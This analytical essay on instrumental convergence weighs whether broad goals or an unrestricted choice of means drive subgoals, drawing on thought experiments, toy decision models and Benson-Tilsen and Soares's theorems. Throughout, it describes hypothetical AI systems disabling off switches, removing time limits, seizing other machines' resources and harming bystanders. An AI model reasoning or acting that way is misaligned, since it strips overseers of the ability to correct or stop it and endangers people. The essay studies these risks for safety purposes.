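# Do instrumental subgoals come from broad goals or from an unrestricted choice of means?

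## Narrow goals, broad goals and the range of available means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Researchers who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be dangerous often base their argument on it, because it would explain how a system could come into conflict with people even if nobody built it to do harm. Stephen Omohundro described such tendencies in 2008 as "basic drives" of AI systems. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis the form that later writers usually cite.

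A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental subgoal* is something it pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of drivers who have many different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. Reaching the destination is the final goal, and getting fuel is the instrumental subgoal.

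Suppose a company gives an AI system the small goal of finishing one report and lets it run any command on a computer with an internet connection. Some ways of finishing the report may involve taking over another machine, or disabling the timer that would shut the system down halfway through. Perhaps the system would have little reason to do either, because the job needs so little and lasts an hour, and only systems with large and lasting goals cause trouble. Or perhaps a small goal offers no protection once the choice of means is unrestricted. Developers can make systems a good deal safer by giving them small tasks if large goals are the source of the trouble, but if free choice of means is the source, they have to limit what a system can do or what it can consider doing.

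A system's final goal is whatever one would best describe the system as optimizing. A chess program has a final goal in this sense, even though it doesn't want to win. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) rejects the idea that AI systems will develop dangerous drives, but accepts that it is useful to describe algorithms as having goals.

### Two claims in one thesis

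Bostrom says that attaining certain instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and many situations. From this he infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, resources and better technology.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes the claim that resources are useful to an agent that has them from the claim that the agent would be rational to pursue them. Only the second can be used to predict how a system will behave, and the inference to it from the first is weaker than it looks. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his own ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take. Whether an agent will pursue something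 depends on what the pursuit requires, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be and what else the agent could be doing.

One could reply that a very capable system would face much lower costs than a person does. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the costs low has already assumed something about the system's desires. This answer seems to overlook that costs can come from the goal itself. If the goal is to have a report by noon, every minute spent on a detour counts against the detour, and a more skillful system needs fewer minutes. Bostrom makes a related concession that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find that gathering them is not worthwhile. The thesis therefore took the costs of the means into account from the start, even if short summaries tend to leave this out.

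*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a precise definition of "convergent". Roughly, a subgoal is convergent if a rational agent would more likely than not pursue it when the agent's final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favored in advance and none ruled out. The definition depends on the share of goals that would lead an agent to pursue the subgoal. It doesn't separate narrow goals from broad ones, which requires other distinctions.

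### Breadth of ends

Breadth of ends is how much of the world a final goal concerns, and for how long. It also helps to ask whether the goal can ever be finished. These measures can vary independently. Keeping one room at 20 degrees forever concerns a tiny part of the world but has no end. Ending a famine by Friday concerns a great deal of the world for a few days. Calculating the digits of pi, one of Bostrom's examples, concerns almost nothing in the physical world and can never be completed.

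In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) attribute instrumental subgoals mainly to broad goals. A system that fetches coffee has a reason to survive only for as long as the fetching takes, whereas broader goals would produce subgoals on a much larger scale and over much longer periods. Besides size and duration, their definition of a "broadly-scoped" goal includes goals that apply to a wide range of tasks or to unprecedented situations. They expect such goals to arise when developers train systems on tasks "with many available strategies". But a system that can cope with unprecedented situations by inventing new strategies has a large choice of means, whatever its goal is. Their definition therefore doesn't separate the breadth of a goal from the range of available means.

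Rendall (2026), in *Paperclips, broad- and narrow-scope goals, and the over-verification problem*, argues that a limit on quantity is not enough to make a goal narrow without a limit on time, since a system with no deadline might go on checking its work indefinitely. How short the deadline must be depends on how fast the system can act. Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. Breaking into other computers for extra processing power might help in principle, but there may be no time to do it. A system that could do it in thirty seconds would have time, even with the same goal.

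### Flexibility of means

Flexibility of means is how many kinds of action a system can find, evaluate and carry out to pursue its goal. It depends on which actions are possible (the *action space*), which courses of action the system's model of its situation contains (its *represented options*), and how deeply the system searches among them.

A chess engine scores very high on depth and very low on the rest. It is a *closed-action optimizer*, which searches hard but only over a fixed list of moves inside a fixed model. DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, is another. Rob Bensinger observes in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023) that AlphaGo reasons only about sequences of board positions, never about sequences of physical world states. A *language-model agent*, meaning a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a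 command line or a browser, is closer to the opposite case. A command line accepts nearly any instruction that the computer can execute, but the agent may consider only a handful of them.

The gap between the options that exist and those a system considers matters for predicting its behavior. Carlsmith points out that a system's search may miss a plan for seizing power, even one the system would have preferred if it had considered it. Bostrom expects the gap to shrink as intelligence grows, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize the instrumental reasons that apply to it.

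Bensinger's essay contains perhaps the boldest version of the view that means are what count. He imagines a plan drawn at random from all the plans that would succeed at some extremely hard task, such as inventing a fast software emulation of the human brain. He claims that executing it would very probably kill everyone, because plans for hard tasks succeed more often if they also gather resources and remove threats. He therefore locates the danger in the task itself. The task is one invention, so it is fairly narrow by the test of completion, though it is much harder than writing a report.

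In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, the AI researcher Alex Turner objects that a set of possible plans has no effect until something chooses among them. He imagines standing in a hallway with apples at one end and bananas at the other, each behind a one-way door. The layout prevents him from having both, but it doesn't determine which door he takes, or whether he takes either. Similarly, a system that always picks the plan with the best chance of success will behave differently from one that rejects unsafe plans and accepts a lower chance. Turner is right about this, so any comparison of ends with means has to keep the rule for choosing plans the same. The comparison below assumes a system that picks whatever it estimates will serve its goal best.

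### Four kinds of system

The *ends hypothesis* is that instrumental subgoals come from broad final goals. The *means hypothesis* is that they come from a free choice among many means, even when the final goal is narrow. The final goal can be narrow or broad, and the choice of means can be restricted or free, which gives four cases.

| | Closed list of actions | Open-ended actions |
|---|---|---|
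| **Narrow goal** | Chess engine playing one game. Ends hypothesis: no grab for resources. Means hypothesis: none either. | Agent with a command line and one report to finish. Ends hypothesis: subgoals stay small and end with the task. Means hypothesis: it takes extra resources or resists shutdown wherever that helps. |
| **Broad goal** | Adviser that ranks a fixed list of policies for national welfare. Ends hypothesis: pressure toward influence and survival. Means hypothesis: nothing beyond what the list offers. | Autonomous agent with the task of improving national welfare. Both hypotheses: it seeks resources and resists shutdown. |

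Chess engines and autonomous national planners cannot show which hypothesis is right, because the breadth of the goal and the range of available means vary together in these examples, and both hypotheses therefore make the same predictions. For the same reason, the good behavior of chess engines does not prove that narrow goals are safe, nor does an imagined world-spanning planner prove that broad goals are unsafe.

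The report-writing agent is a better test. If it copies a password to reach a faster machine, that supports the means hypothesis. If it leaves the password alone, that supports the ends hypothesis only if the faster machine would have helped and the agent was aware of the option.

A closed list of policies can still allow the policy adviser to seek power. If the list includes an item such as "give the advisory system control of the budget", the adviser may rank it first without any inventiveness. Even a list without such items leaves some room, because officials react to rankings, and a ranking might influence whether they keep the adviser in service. The adviser could exploit that only if its model included the officials. A ranking program that scores policies against economic data has no such model, so the means hypothesis gives the more plausible prediction for that program.

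There is also a joint view, on which instrumental subgoals depend on both how broad a system's goals are and what means are available to it. Carlsmith's essay is close to this view. He asks how a system's options and motivations combine, and gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system for about $10 million, with even odds of getting away with it. Whether she does it depends on how much she wants the money, how content she is with her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. On the joint view, we should expect the report-writing agent to misbehave in some settings and not in others, depending on what it would have to do and risk to get the extra resources.

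### A four-state model

Much of the mathematical work on instrumental subgoals uses a *Markov decision process* (MDP). A *state* describes the situation at one moment. In each state the agent has a set of *actions*, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. A *reward* is a number for how well a step serves the goal. A *policy* is a rule that names an action for every state. The *discount rate*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward counts for γ times as much if it comes one step later and γ² times as much if it comes two steps later. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Tarsney notes that in the standard version the agent moves through a finite set of states forever. He prefers finite decision trees, in which only the final outcome matters.

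The model of the report-writing agent has four states: *ordinary* (no report yet, one computer), *equipped* (no report yet, an extra server), *delivered* and *failed*. From *ordinary*, the action "write" leads to *delivered* with probability 0.6 and to *failed* with probability 0.4, while "acquire" leads to *equipped* with certainty. From *equipped*, "write" succeeds with probability 0.9. Delivering the report earns a reward of 1, and nothing more happens after delivery or failure.

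Writing at once is worth 0.6. Getting the server first is worth 0.9γ, because success comes one step later. Getting the server is therefore better whenever γ is above two thirds. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.81, and at γ = 0.5 it is worth 0.45. So a patient agent acquires extra resources even when its goal is about as narrow as one could write down. Without the action "acquire", the same agent with the same goal writes at once.

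This result seems to favour the means hypothesis, but it assumes that acquiring the server carries no penalty. Suppose "acquire" instead gives a reward of −0.5. At γ = 0.9 the server route now yields 0.31, which is less than writing at once. If the goal is then broadened to an endless series of reports, with one attempt per step and a failed attempt using up only that step, writing on the ordinary computer is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Getting the server first is worth 8.1 − 0.5 = 7.6, so the agent gets the server. The broader goal spreads a one-time penalty over many more rewards. Without the penalty, broadening the goal would not have changed the choice, since the threshold for γ is two thirds in both versions. The figures are invented, and the size of the penalty for a real agent is an empirical matter, but the example shows how each hypothesis could be right, depending on that penalty.

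The model also assumes that the agent knows its own table of actions and probabilities. Real systems have to work from whatever model of their environment they have. PlaNet, a 2018 system that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, learns to estimate its current state, to predict how actions change that state, and to predict reward. It then generates many sequences of actions and scores each by its total predicted reward. If a planner of this kind had no representation of a second server, its search would not find the action "acquire", even if the server were available.

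## Informal arguments that a narrow goal is enough

The case for the means hypothesis began with thought experiments. In most of them, a machine has a small, harmless task, so that nobody can attribute the bad outcome to the task itself.

### Chess, mathematics, paperclips and coffee

Omohundro (2008) argues that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without caring who gets hurt, unless its designers take special precautions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk about that paper, he defines an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to accomplish its goal. The robot can't play chess once it is unplugged, so any action that lets someone unplug it scores very badly. It will also gather space, time, energy and matter, because they are useful for almost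 any goal.

Omohundro doesn't expect barriers to help much. He discusses them in connection with self-improvement, which he also counts among the drives. If designers block the robot's access to its own code, the block becomes another problem for it to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing itself, it may build a second program and improve that one. He thinks the basic logic is obvious. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) makes the case for self-protection in one conditional sentence about chess and reports that his nine-year-old nephew can explain it to friends.

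However, the chess robot's goal is less narrow than it looks, because it covers all the chess the robot could ever play. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later piece on Omohundro's website, describes the robot resisting an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. A robot that had to finish one game and stop would lose nothing if someone unplugged it afterwards. In a 2014 passage that Gallow quotes, Bostrom writes that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, possibly including people. That goal is also open-ended, because the decimals never run out and the machine could always use another computer to calculate more of them.

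Writers on AI risk often credit a similar story to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. In it, a machine has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and converts the Earth or the whole solar system into computers to do so. The credit is uncertain, because *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, traces the idea only "possibly" to Minsky, and in slightly different words. There is better evidence for a version about chess. Muehlhauser, in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, quotes the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. Drexler recalled in 2015 that Minsky had told him, in about 1990, that a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn everything in the universe into computers as a step toward that goal. The word "perfect" matters because a laptop can play very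 good chess, but perfect play requires working out an astronomical number of positions, so more hardware would stay useful for a very long time.

Minsky (1984) came close to the means hypothesis in his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. He warned against leaving "the choice of means" to our servants, whether or not we program them, because a greater range of methods exposes us to more accidents. But he was worried about a servant that misinterprets the goal, as in the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. The Riemann machine interprets its goal correctly and causes harm through the way it proves the theorem. Minsky's warning is a reason to restrict means, but it isn't evidence that an unrestricted choice of means produces subgoals such as survival.

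In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is limited to making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the agent still cannot be entirely certain that it has met the target, since a sensor may be faulty or the count may be wrong. If it values only the probability that it has met the target, it always has a reason to count again and to get more computing power to look for mistakes. Limiting the number of paperclips doesn't remove this reason to acquire resources, because it comes from the agent's uncertainty.

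Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example with the narrowest goal. In Scientific American, he describes a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. Russell writes that it would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. Nobody has to program the robot to want to survive, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

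| Goal | When it ends | Use for extra resources or protection |
|---|---|---|
| Play chess | Never | More games and better play |
| Calculate digits of pi | Never | More digits |
| Make a million paperclips | When the agent is certain of the count, so never | Fewer doubts about the count |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | When the machine has a proof | A larger search for the proof |
| Fetch one coffee | Within minutes | Less risk of interruption |

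Someone who believes the ends hypothesis can easily accept the chess and pi stories, because those goals go on forever. The paperclip story is only slightly harder to accept, since a deadline would end the counting. The Riemann and coffee machines are the main challenge to the hypothesis. Of their two tasks, proving the theorem is extremely hard and fetching the coffee is easy.

### Five premises

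The coffee robot will disable its off switch only if all of the following are true:

1. The option exists. The robot can physically reach the switch, or has some other way of making it useless.
2. The robot can conceive of the option, which requires a model of the world that contains the switch and what the switch does.
3. Disabling the switch raises the robot's expected success.
4. The cost of doing so, as the robot counts costs, is lower than the gain.
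5. Nothing else that the robot values forbids it.

None of these premises is about how broad the goal is, so the argument can seem to apply to every goal. Breadth still matters indirectly, because it affects how much the robot has to gain.

Suppose the robot succeeds in fetching the coffee with probability 0.99, and disabling the switch would raise this to 0.995. If a successful delivery is worth 1 and the robot values nothing else, it disables the switch. It would do so even for a gain of one in a million, however much this harmed other people, because it gives that harm no weight. Now suppose the robot assigns a penalty of 0.01 to tampering with the switch, perhaps because tampering takes time or because its designers made it averse to tampering. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.995 − 0.01 = 0.985, which is less than 0.99, so the robot leaves the switch alone, as it would with any penalty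 above 0.005.

The same arithmetic shows when an agent stops taking precautions. If each further precaution halves the remaining risk of failure but has a drawback as bad as a 0.001 drop in the probability of success, the first three are worth taking because they add 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.00125 to that probability. The fourth would add only 0.000625, so the agent stops with a 0.99875 probability of success. If precautions had no drawback, the agent would never stop, as with Bostrom's paperclip counter.

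A broader goal changes the result if one precaution covers many successes. If the robot has to fetch several coffees and tampering carries a one-time penalty of 0.01, the choice is a tie at two coffees and tampering is worthwhile at three. According to Drexler, Minsky also remarked that learning language is, for an infant, a subgoal of getting a drink of water. The subgoal is huge and the goal is tiny, but an infant will want thousands of drinks, and crying would be a better way to get just one.

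The thought experiments get much of their force from leaving out penalties for the agent's actions. Omohundro acknowledges this when he says that a system has no particular prior concern about whom it hurts in getting resources. A defender of the means hypothesis can reply that adding the penalties is harder than it sounds. The designers may penalize touching the switch but forget to penalize locking the door to the room it is in. An agent that can search through a thousand precautions needs to find only one that its designers forgot to penalize. This is probably the best informal argument for the means hypothesis, because the danger grows with the number of options the agent can find, while the goal stays narrow.

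Other critics dispute that the machine can conceive of the option at all. Responsible Intelligent Systems argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined it for. On this view, a program that leaves the search space to win is "impossible by definition". That seems right for a program whose goal is a property of board positions. But Omohundro was describing a different machine, a robot he defined as a system that acts in the world. If the robot's model includes its own plug, its goal can apply to plans that involve the plug.

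In a discussion below the online post *Against Instrumental Convergence*, one commenter suggested that planning backwards from a desired outcome might be enough to produce convergent subgoals, since any such planner could notice that power makes more outcomes possible. The original poster answered with the example of a chess program that plans backwards from victory but considers only chess moves, so it never considers resisting shutdown. Another commenter replied that this program would still have convergent subgoals, but only within chess. On that account, backward planning produces a subgoal such as survival only if the system's model covers the world in which it could be shut down.

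The post itself also objects that if people search for a program that can run a paperclip factory, they will find one that runs it well enough to pass their test and has no tendency to do more. Such a program may stop at 0.99 even if a further precaution has no downside. This is a reasonable doubt about whether future systems will maximize anything, but it doesn't help us choose between the ends and means hypotheses, because a system that does only enough to pass a test may be harmless under either.

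### The argument from the space of plans

Bensinger tries to make the case without describing any particular machine. He wrote his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a more basic introduction to the dangers listed in *AGI Ruin*, by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bensinger considers a plan drawn at random from those that would achieve brain emulation. Carrying it out would usually require gathering resources, removing threats, and developing knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. Humans count as both a resource and a threat. He thinks some successful plans are safe, but the vast majority are not. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he adds that people who expect disaster actually base this on a probabilistic judgement from many lines of evidence rather than a crisp deduction.

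This argument depends much more on how hard the goal is to reach than on which goal it is. Bensinger restricts his claim to states of the world that are "sufficiently-hard-to-reach", and his sampling rule shows why. He weights plans by their length, presumably so that shorter plans count for more. Suppose each additional bit of length halves a plan's weight. A plan that takes over the café's computers before buying the coffee might need ten more bits than a plan that just buys the coffee, which divides its weight by 1,024. If the takeover raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.995, selecting for success multiplies its relative weight by only about 1.005. By weight, nearly all of the successful plans therefore just buy the coffee. Short plans for brain emulation, however, almost never work. If ten extra bits of gathering resources make such a plan ten thousand times as likely to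 succeed, they more than make up for the added length.

Real systems don't draw plans at random, as Turner's objection in the previous section highlights. Bensinger nevertheless believes that current machine learning will produce systems that are more like random plans than like the plans of brilliant, well-meaning people. A commenter on the MIRI essay objected to thinking of trained networks this way, because training favors simple solutions among those that perform well. This objection does little to weaken the sampling story, which is about plans rather than networks and already favors short plans. But it does affect whether the story describes the systems that developers will build.

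Bensinger also says that, to be safer, such a system would need internal machinery that selects from a much narrower range of plans that are far less dangerous but still powerful enough to accomplish something important. He doubts that anyone knows how to build this. His remedy restricts means and leaves the goal as it is, so his argument supports the means hypothesis, at least for hard tasks.

### Milk as soon as possible

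Gallow offers a counterexample similar to the coffee robot. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for Sia to improve her own cognition, develop advanced technology, hoard resources or reuse anyone's atoms, because any of these would delay the delivery.

In terms of the five premises, extra resources might raise Sia's chance of delivering the milk, but they aren't worth pursuing here because the drawback of getting them outweighs the gain. As with the report due by noon, that drawback comes from the goal itself, so no designer has to remember to add it.

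But the agent's hurry protects people only against slow means. An agent in a hurry has a reason to run red lights, push past other customers and, if it can do so quickly, stop anyone who tries to switch it off on the way to the store. Gallow's list of things that Sia has no need to pursue doesn't include survival. The milk example is therefore good evidence that a narrow goal can make hoarding pointless, but much weaker evidence that it makes an agent safe to interrupt. Gallow grants that the existence of such goals doesn't refute the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is about what agents are likely to do.

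### Hard tasks

Sia has little use for preparation because the store is close and the milk is ready to buy. Some comments on Gallow's draft consider longer tasks. One commenter argued that one-off decisions leave out the main point of instrumental convergence, which is to put oneself in a better position for later. He proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers over a million time steps. An ordinary action makes a small edit to the numbers, but the agent can first spend time on technology that makes its later edits more powerful. He expected the agent to begin with the technology for the vast majority of randomly drawn goals.

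Gallow replied that two tendencies oppose each other in such a world. An early action that opens up more choices is part of more plans, which makes it more likely, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes them less likely. He said he had no idea which tendency would be stronger. The commenter then removed both by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions fixed. The commenter also pointed out that Gallow's proof, on which any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred, is compatible with almost all of the best plans beginning with technology, because a million different plans can share a first step.

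The commenter is probably right about his imagined world, but a goal drawn at random there depends on all 1,000 numbers at every one of the million steps, which makes it about as broad as a goal can be. His reply supports convergence for broad goals but doesn't apply to the milk example.

One can adapt the commenter's world to a narrow goal by making the agent's only task to raise a single number as soon as possible. The commenter suggested that an ordinary edit adds 0.01 and an amplified one adds 0.1. Suppose that acquiring the technology takes one step, as does each edit. To raise the number by 0.01, the agent needs one ordinary edit, and acquiring the technology would waste time. To raise it by 1, the agent needs 100 steps with ordinary edits but only 11 with the technology, including the step to acquire it. So an agent in a hurry with a very narrow goal still prepares first if the task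 is long enough, as Sia would if there were no milk for a thousand miles.

Difficulty has the same effect on probabilities. If the Riemann machine has a 5 percent chance of finding a proof on its own hardware and a 50 percent chance with a thousand times as much, the gain is 0.45. A penalty of 0.01, which was enough to keep the coffee robot away from its switch, would not deter the machine. The replies to Gallow therefore restore the argument for hard tasks, provided that a lack of resources is what makes them hard. If the proof depends on an idea that more computation wouldn't help the machine find, extra hardware barely raises its chance of success, and even a small penalty deters it. The machine must also be able to get the hardware, think of getting it, and have no values that rule out getting it.

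Tarsney reaches a compatible conclusion with a different argument. He finds that power is a convergent subgoal, but that this often predicts little because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Whether an agent has that chance depends on what it can do, and such an agent could have a narrow goal or a broad one.

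The argument is weaker for easy tasks because they leave little room for improvement, so even a small downside outweighs the gain. Exterminating bystanders would improve the chances of Russell's robot bringing back a coffee only in very unusual circumstances. The argument is strongest for precautions with almost no downside for the system, and those may be more common for software than for robots. A robot has to go to its switch and tamper with it, while a program with a command line may be able to remove its own time limit with a single command, in which case a gain of 0.005 is enough to justify doing so.

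## A mathematical model in which resources unlock actions

In most of the examples so far, extra resources made a system more likely to succeed at something it could already do, but resources can also make new actions possible. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, both affiliated with MIRI, built a mathematical model of this idea to check the claims of Omohundro and Bostrom. They grant that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is still useful for comparing ends with means, because one can change the agent's goal while keeping its available actions fixed, or change the actions while keeping the goal fixed.

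### Regions, resources and strategies

The model universe has a finite number of regions, each in some state, and time passes in steps. At every step, the agent chooses one action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the action chosen for it.

The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it divides as much of the pool as it likes among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there. With nothing allocated it can always halt, but it may not be able to do much else. Each action returns some resources, which may be fewer or more than the agent allocated. These and any resources the agent held back form the pool for the next step. Regions affect one another only through this pool.

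Besides energy and matter, Benson-Tilsen and Soares count a technology as a resource if having it lets the agent convert some materials into others. They model space travel by giving the agent no effective actions in distant regions until it has obtained and spent certain resources. The agent in this model can therefore widen its choice of means by gathering resources.

A strategy specifies all the actions and allocations up to a final halt. It is feasible if the agent will have the resources it needs at every step. The agent assigns a numerical utility to the final state of each region and carries out a feasible strategy with the highest total utility. Only the final state counts, so a slow strategy is as good as a fast one that reaches the same state.

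### Cheap lunches

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region, so anything it does there is purely instrumental. A *null action* is one that produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a course of action within one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one action produces something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no starting resources.

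Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate cheap lunches with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, because every action has to return what it used. An investment that temporarily leaves the agent with fewer resources qualifies only if one treats the whole investment as a single action.

Suppose the agent has an optimal strategy and is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and that this lunch needs only resources the strategy leaves unallocated. According to Theorem 1, at least one optimal strategy then includes a non-null action in that region. This result is weak because the agent may do equally well by leaving the region's resources alone, in which case the slightest aversion to touching the region would stop it.

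Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the agent is certain to take something. Let *u* be the highest utility it can get from all the other regions without any resources from this one. The theorem requires a plan for the other regions and a cheap lunch in this one, such that:

1. The lunch is compatible with the plan, meaning that it uses only resources the plan doesn't need elsewhere.
2. The lunch provides the resources the plan needs, when it needs them.
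3. The plan achieves a utility higher than *u*.

Then, if the agent is indifferent to the region, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. A strategy that takes nothing from the region gets at most *u* elsewhere, and the region contributes the same amount whatever happens to it, so the plan combined with the lunch does better.

Theorem 3 covers agents that care somewhat about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most Δ*u*, and the plan achieves more than *u* + Δ*u*, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action there.

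The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results for indifferent agents plausible but not new. As an example, he writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He is right that the theorems are unsurprising, but an agent with a narrow goal is normally indifferent to nearly everything. For example, an agent that wants only a finished report is indifferent to every region of the universe that doesn't contain the report.

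### Three bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a *Bit Universe*, in which each region is a short row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X means permanently disordered. At each step the agent may burn one bit in each region, which turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It may also flip one bit in each region between 0 and 1, which uses one unit of energy. The agent wants bits to be 1, and it may care more about this in some regions than in others.

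An example universe has two regions. Region A contains 000, and each 1 there is worth one point to the agent. Region H contains 111, and the agent is indifferent to it. The agent starts with no energy.

If it uses only A, it has to burn one bit there to pay for flipping another, which gives X10. Burning the last 0 would yield a unit of energy but leave nothing to spend it on. The best possible score is 1. With H the agent can do better:

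| Step | Action in H | Action in A | H afterwards | A afterwards | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Burn | None | X11 | 000 | 1 |
| 2 | Burn | Flip | XX1 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | Burn | Flip | XXX | 110 | 1 |
| 4 | None | Flip | XXX | 111 | 0 |

The score is now 3. All the conditions of Theorem 2 hold, because burning H is a free lunch, it supplies the three units the flips require, and 3 is more than 1.

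Suppose we delete the action "burn in H" and change nothing else. The agent has the same goal and still picks the best feasible strategy, but its best score is 1 and H keeps its three bits. The agent could still use a spare unit of energy to flip a bit in H, since it is indifferent to doing so, but it would gain nothing. This result matches the means hypothesis, which predicts that a goal about three bits leads the agent to strip another region if and only if it has an action for doing so.

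### Changing the goal instead

One can also make the goal easier without removing any actions. If the agent wants only one 1 in A, it can do this without H, so the third condition fails. If it wants two, it needs one bit from H. That bit enables the first flip, and burning one of the remaining bits in A enables the second. If it wants three, it needs all of H. So a modest goal protects H in this universe, as long as the agent can fully achieve that goal with what it already has.

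A modest goal is different from a narrow one, though. Suppose the agent also cares about a region B, which also contains 000. Its best score is now 3 without H and 4 with H. H adds one point instead of two because the agent can also burn the bits in B. Broadening the goal has made H less valuable to the agent, though it still burns at least two of the three bits in H.

A broader goal raises the total resources the agent can use. An agent that cares only about A can use at most three bits from outside, while one that cares about a hundred regions like A could use three hundred. This matters for the physicist Frank Tipler's objection that resources are so abundant that powerful machines will leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that plentiful energy elsewhere is not enough, and that one would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. They find this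 implausible, since an average square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about a hundred million more in biomass.

Their reply works for an agent that can always use more resources, but not for one that cares only about A. If we add a region G with three bits that nobody needs, this agent can score 3 without touching H, so it no longer has a reason to burn anything there. But it has no reason to prefer G either, so it may still burn bits in H. This difference doesn't appear in the original Bit Universe, because its agent cares about every region except one.

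In the Bit Universe, the agent can be satisfied with three bits partly because it is certain of the result and has nothing to check. Bostrom's paperclip maker, by contrast, could always use more computing power to check its count.

How much an agent takes also matters for the conclusions people draw from such theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, not just some power. In the model, how much power an agent seeks depends on how many resources can serve its goal as well as on which actions are available, so the ends hypothesis still has some force.

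### An agent that cares about H

Suppose each 1 in H is worth *w* points to the agent. Leaving H alone now gives 1 + 3*w*, burning one bit gives 2 + 2*w*, and burning all three gives 3. The agent burns everything if *w* is below one half, burns one bit if *w* is between one half and one, and leaves H alone if *w* is above one. Theorem 3 guarantees some burning only up to two thirds, so its condition is sufficient but not necessary. Any other loss per bit, such as wear on the agent's equipment, would have the same effect. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the work, includes the proviso that agents extract resources if the usefulness of the resources outweighs the losses from extracting them.

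Thorstad objects that the designers choose the weight *w* on the human region H and could make it large. This would stop the agent from burning H, but it might not help the people who live there. If those people want H to contain 010, an agent with a large *w* will burn two bits of A to turn H into 111. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent is unlikely to leave H as people want it, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad correctly answers that the theorems don't support this premise, which is a claim about the goals designers will manage to give machines.

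He also proposes simpler repairs. The agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability or by its square. If the probability is 0.5 for burning any of H, multiplying by it gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is still more than 1, while multiplying by its square gives 0.75, which is less. Or the agent could ignore every act whose probability is below some threshold. If the estimates are good, this has the same effect as deleting "burn in H", and it likewise lowers the agent's score from 3 to 1.

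### What the result depends on

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources "are never detrimental", because they can only add to the agent's freedom of action. This is true in their model, where unused resources stay in the pool and do no harm. Tarsney proves a similar result in his own framework: an agent never does worse by gaining options if it keeps all its old ones. But he adds that most real choices involve tradeoffs, so each action rules out something another would have allowed. He also thinks the special rules for regions and resources in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model limit how much it can support a general thesis.

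The model also lets strategies run for as long as necessary. The proofs for the Bit Universe add burns and flips to a finished strategy without penalty. If only the state after two steps counted, the agent could make just one flip, and burning a bit from A would enable it just as burning one from H would. Its best score would be 1 with or without H. With three steps, H raises the best score from 1 to 2, and the agent needs four steps to reach 3. A deadline that is part of the goal can therefore remove the reason to take resources, as it did for Gallow's milk-delivering agent.

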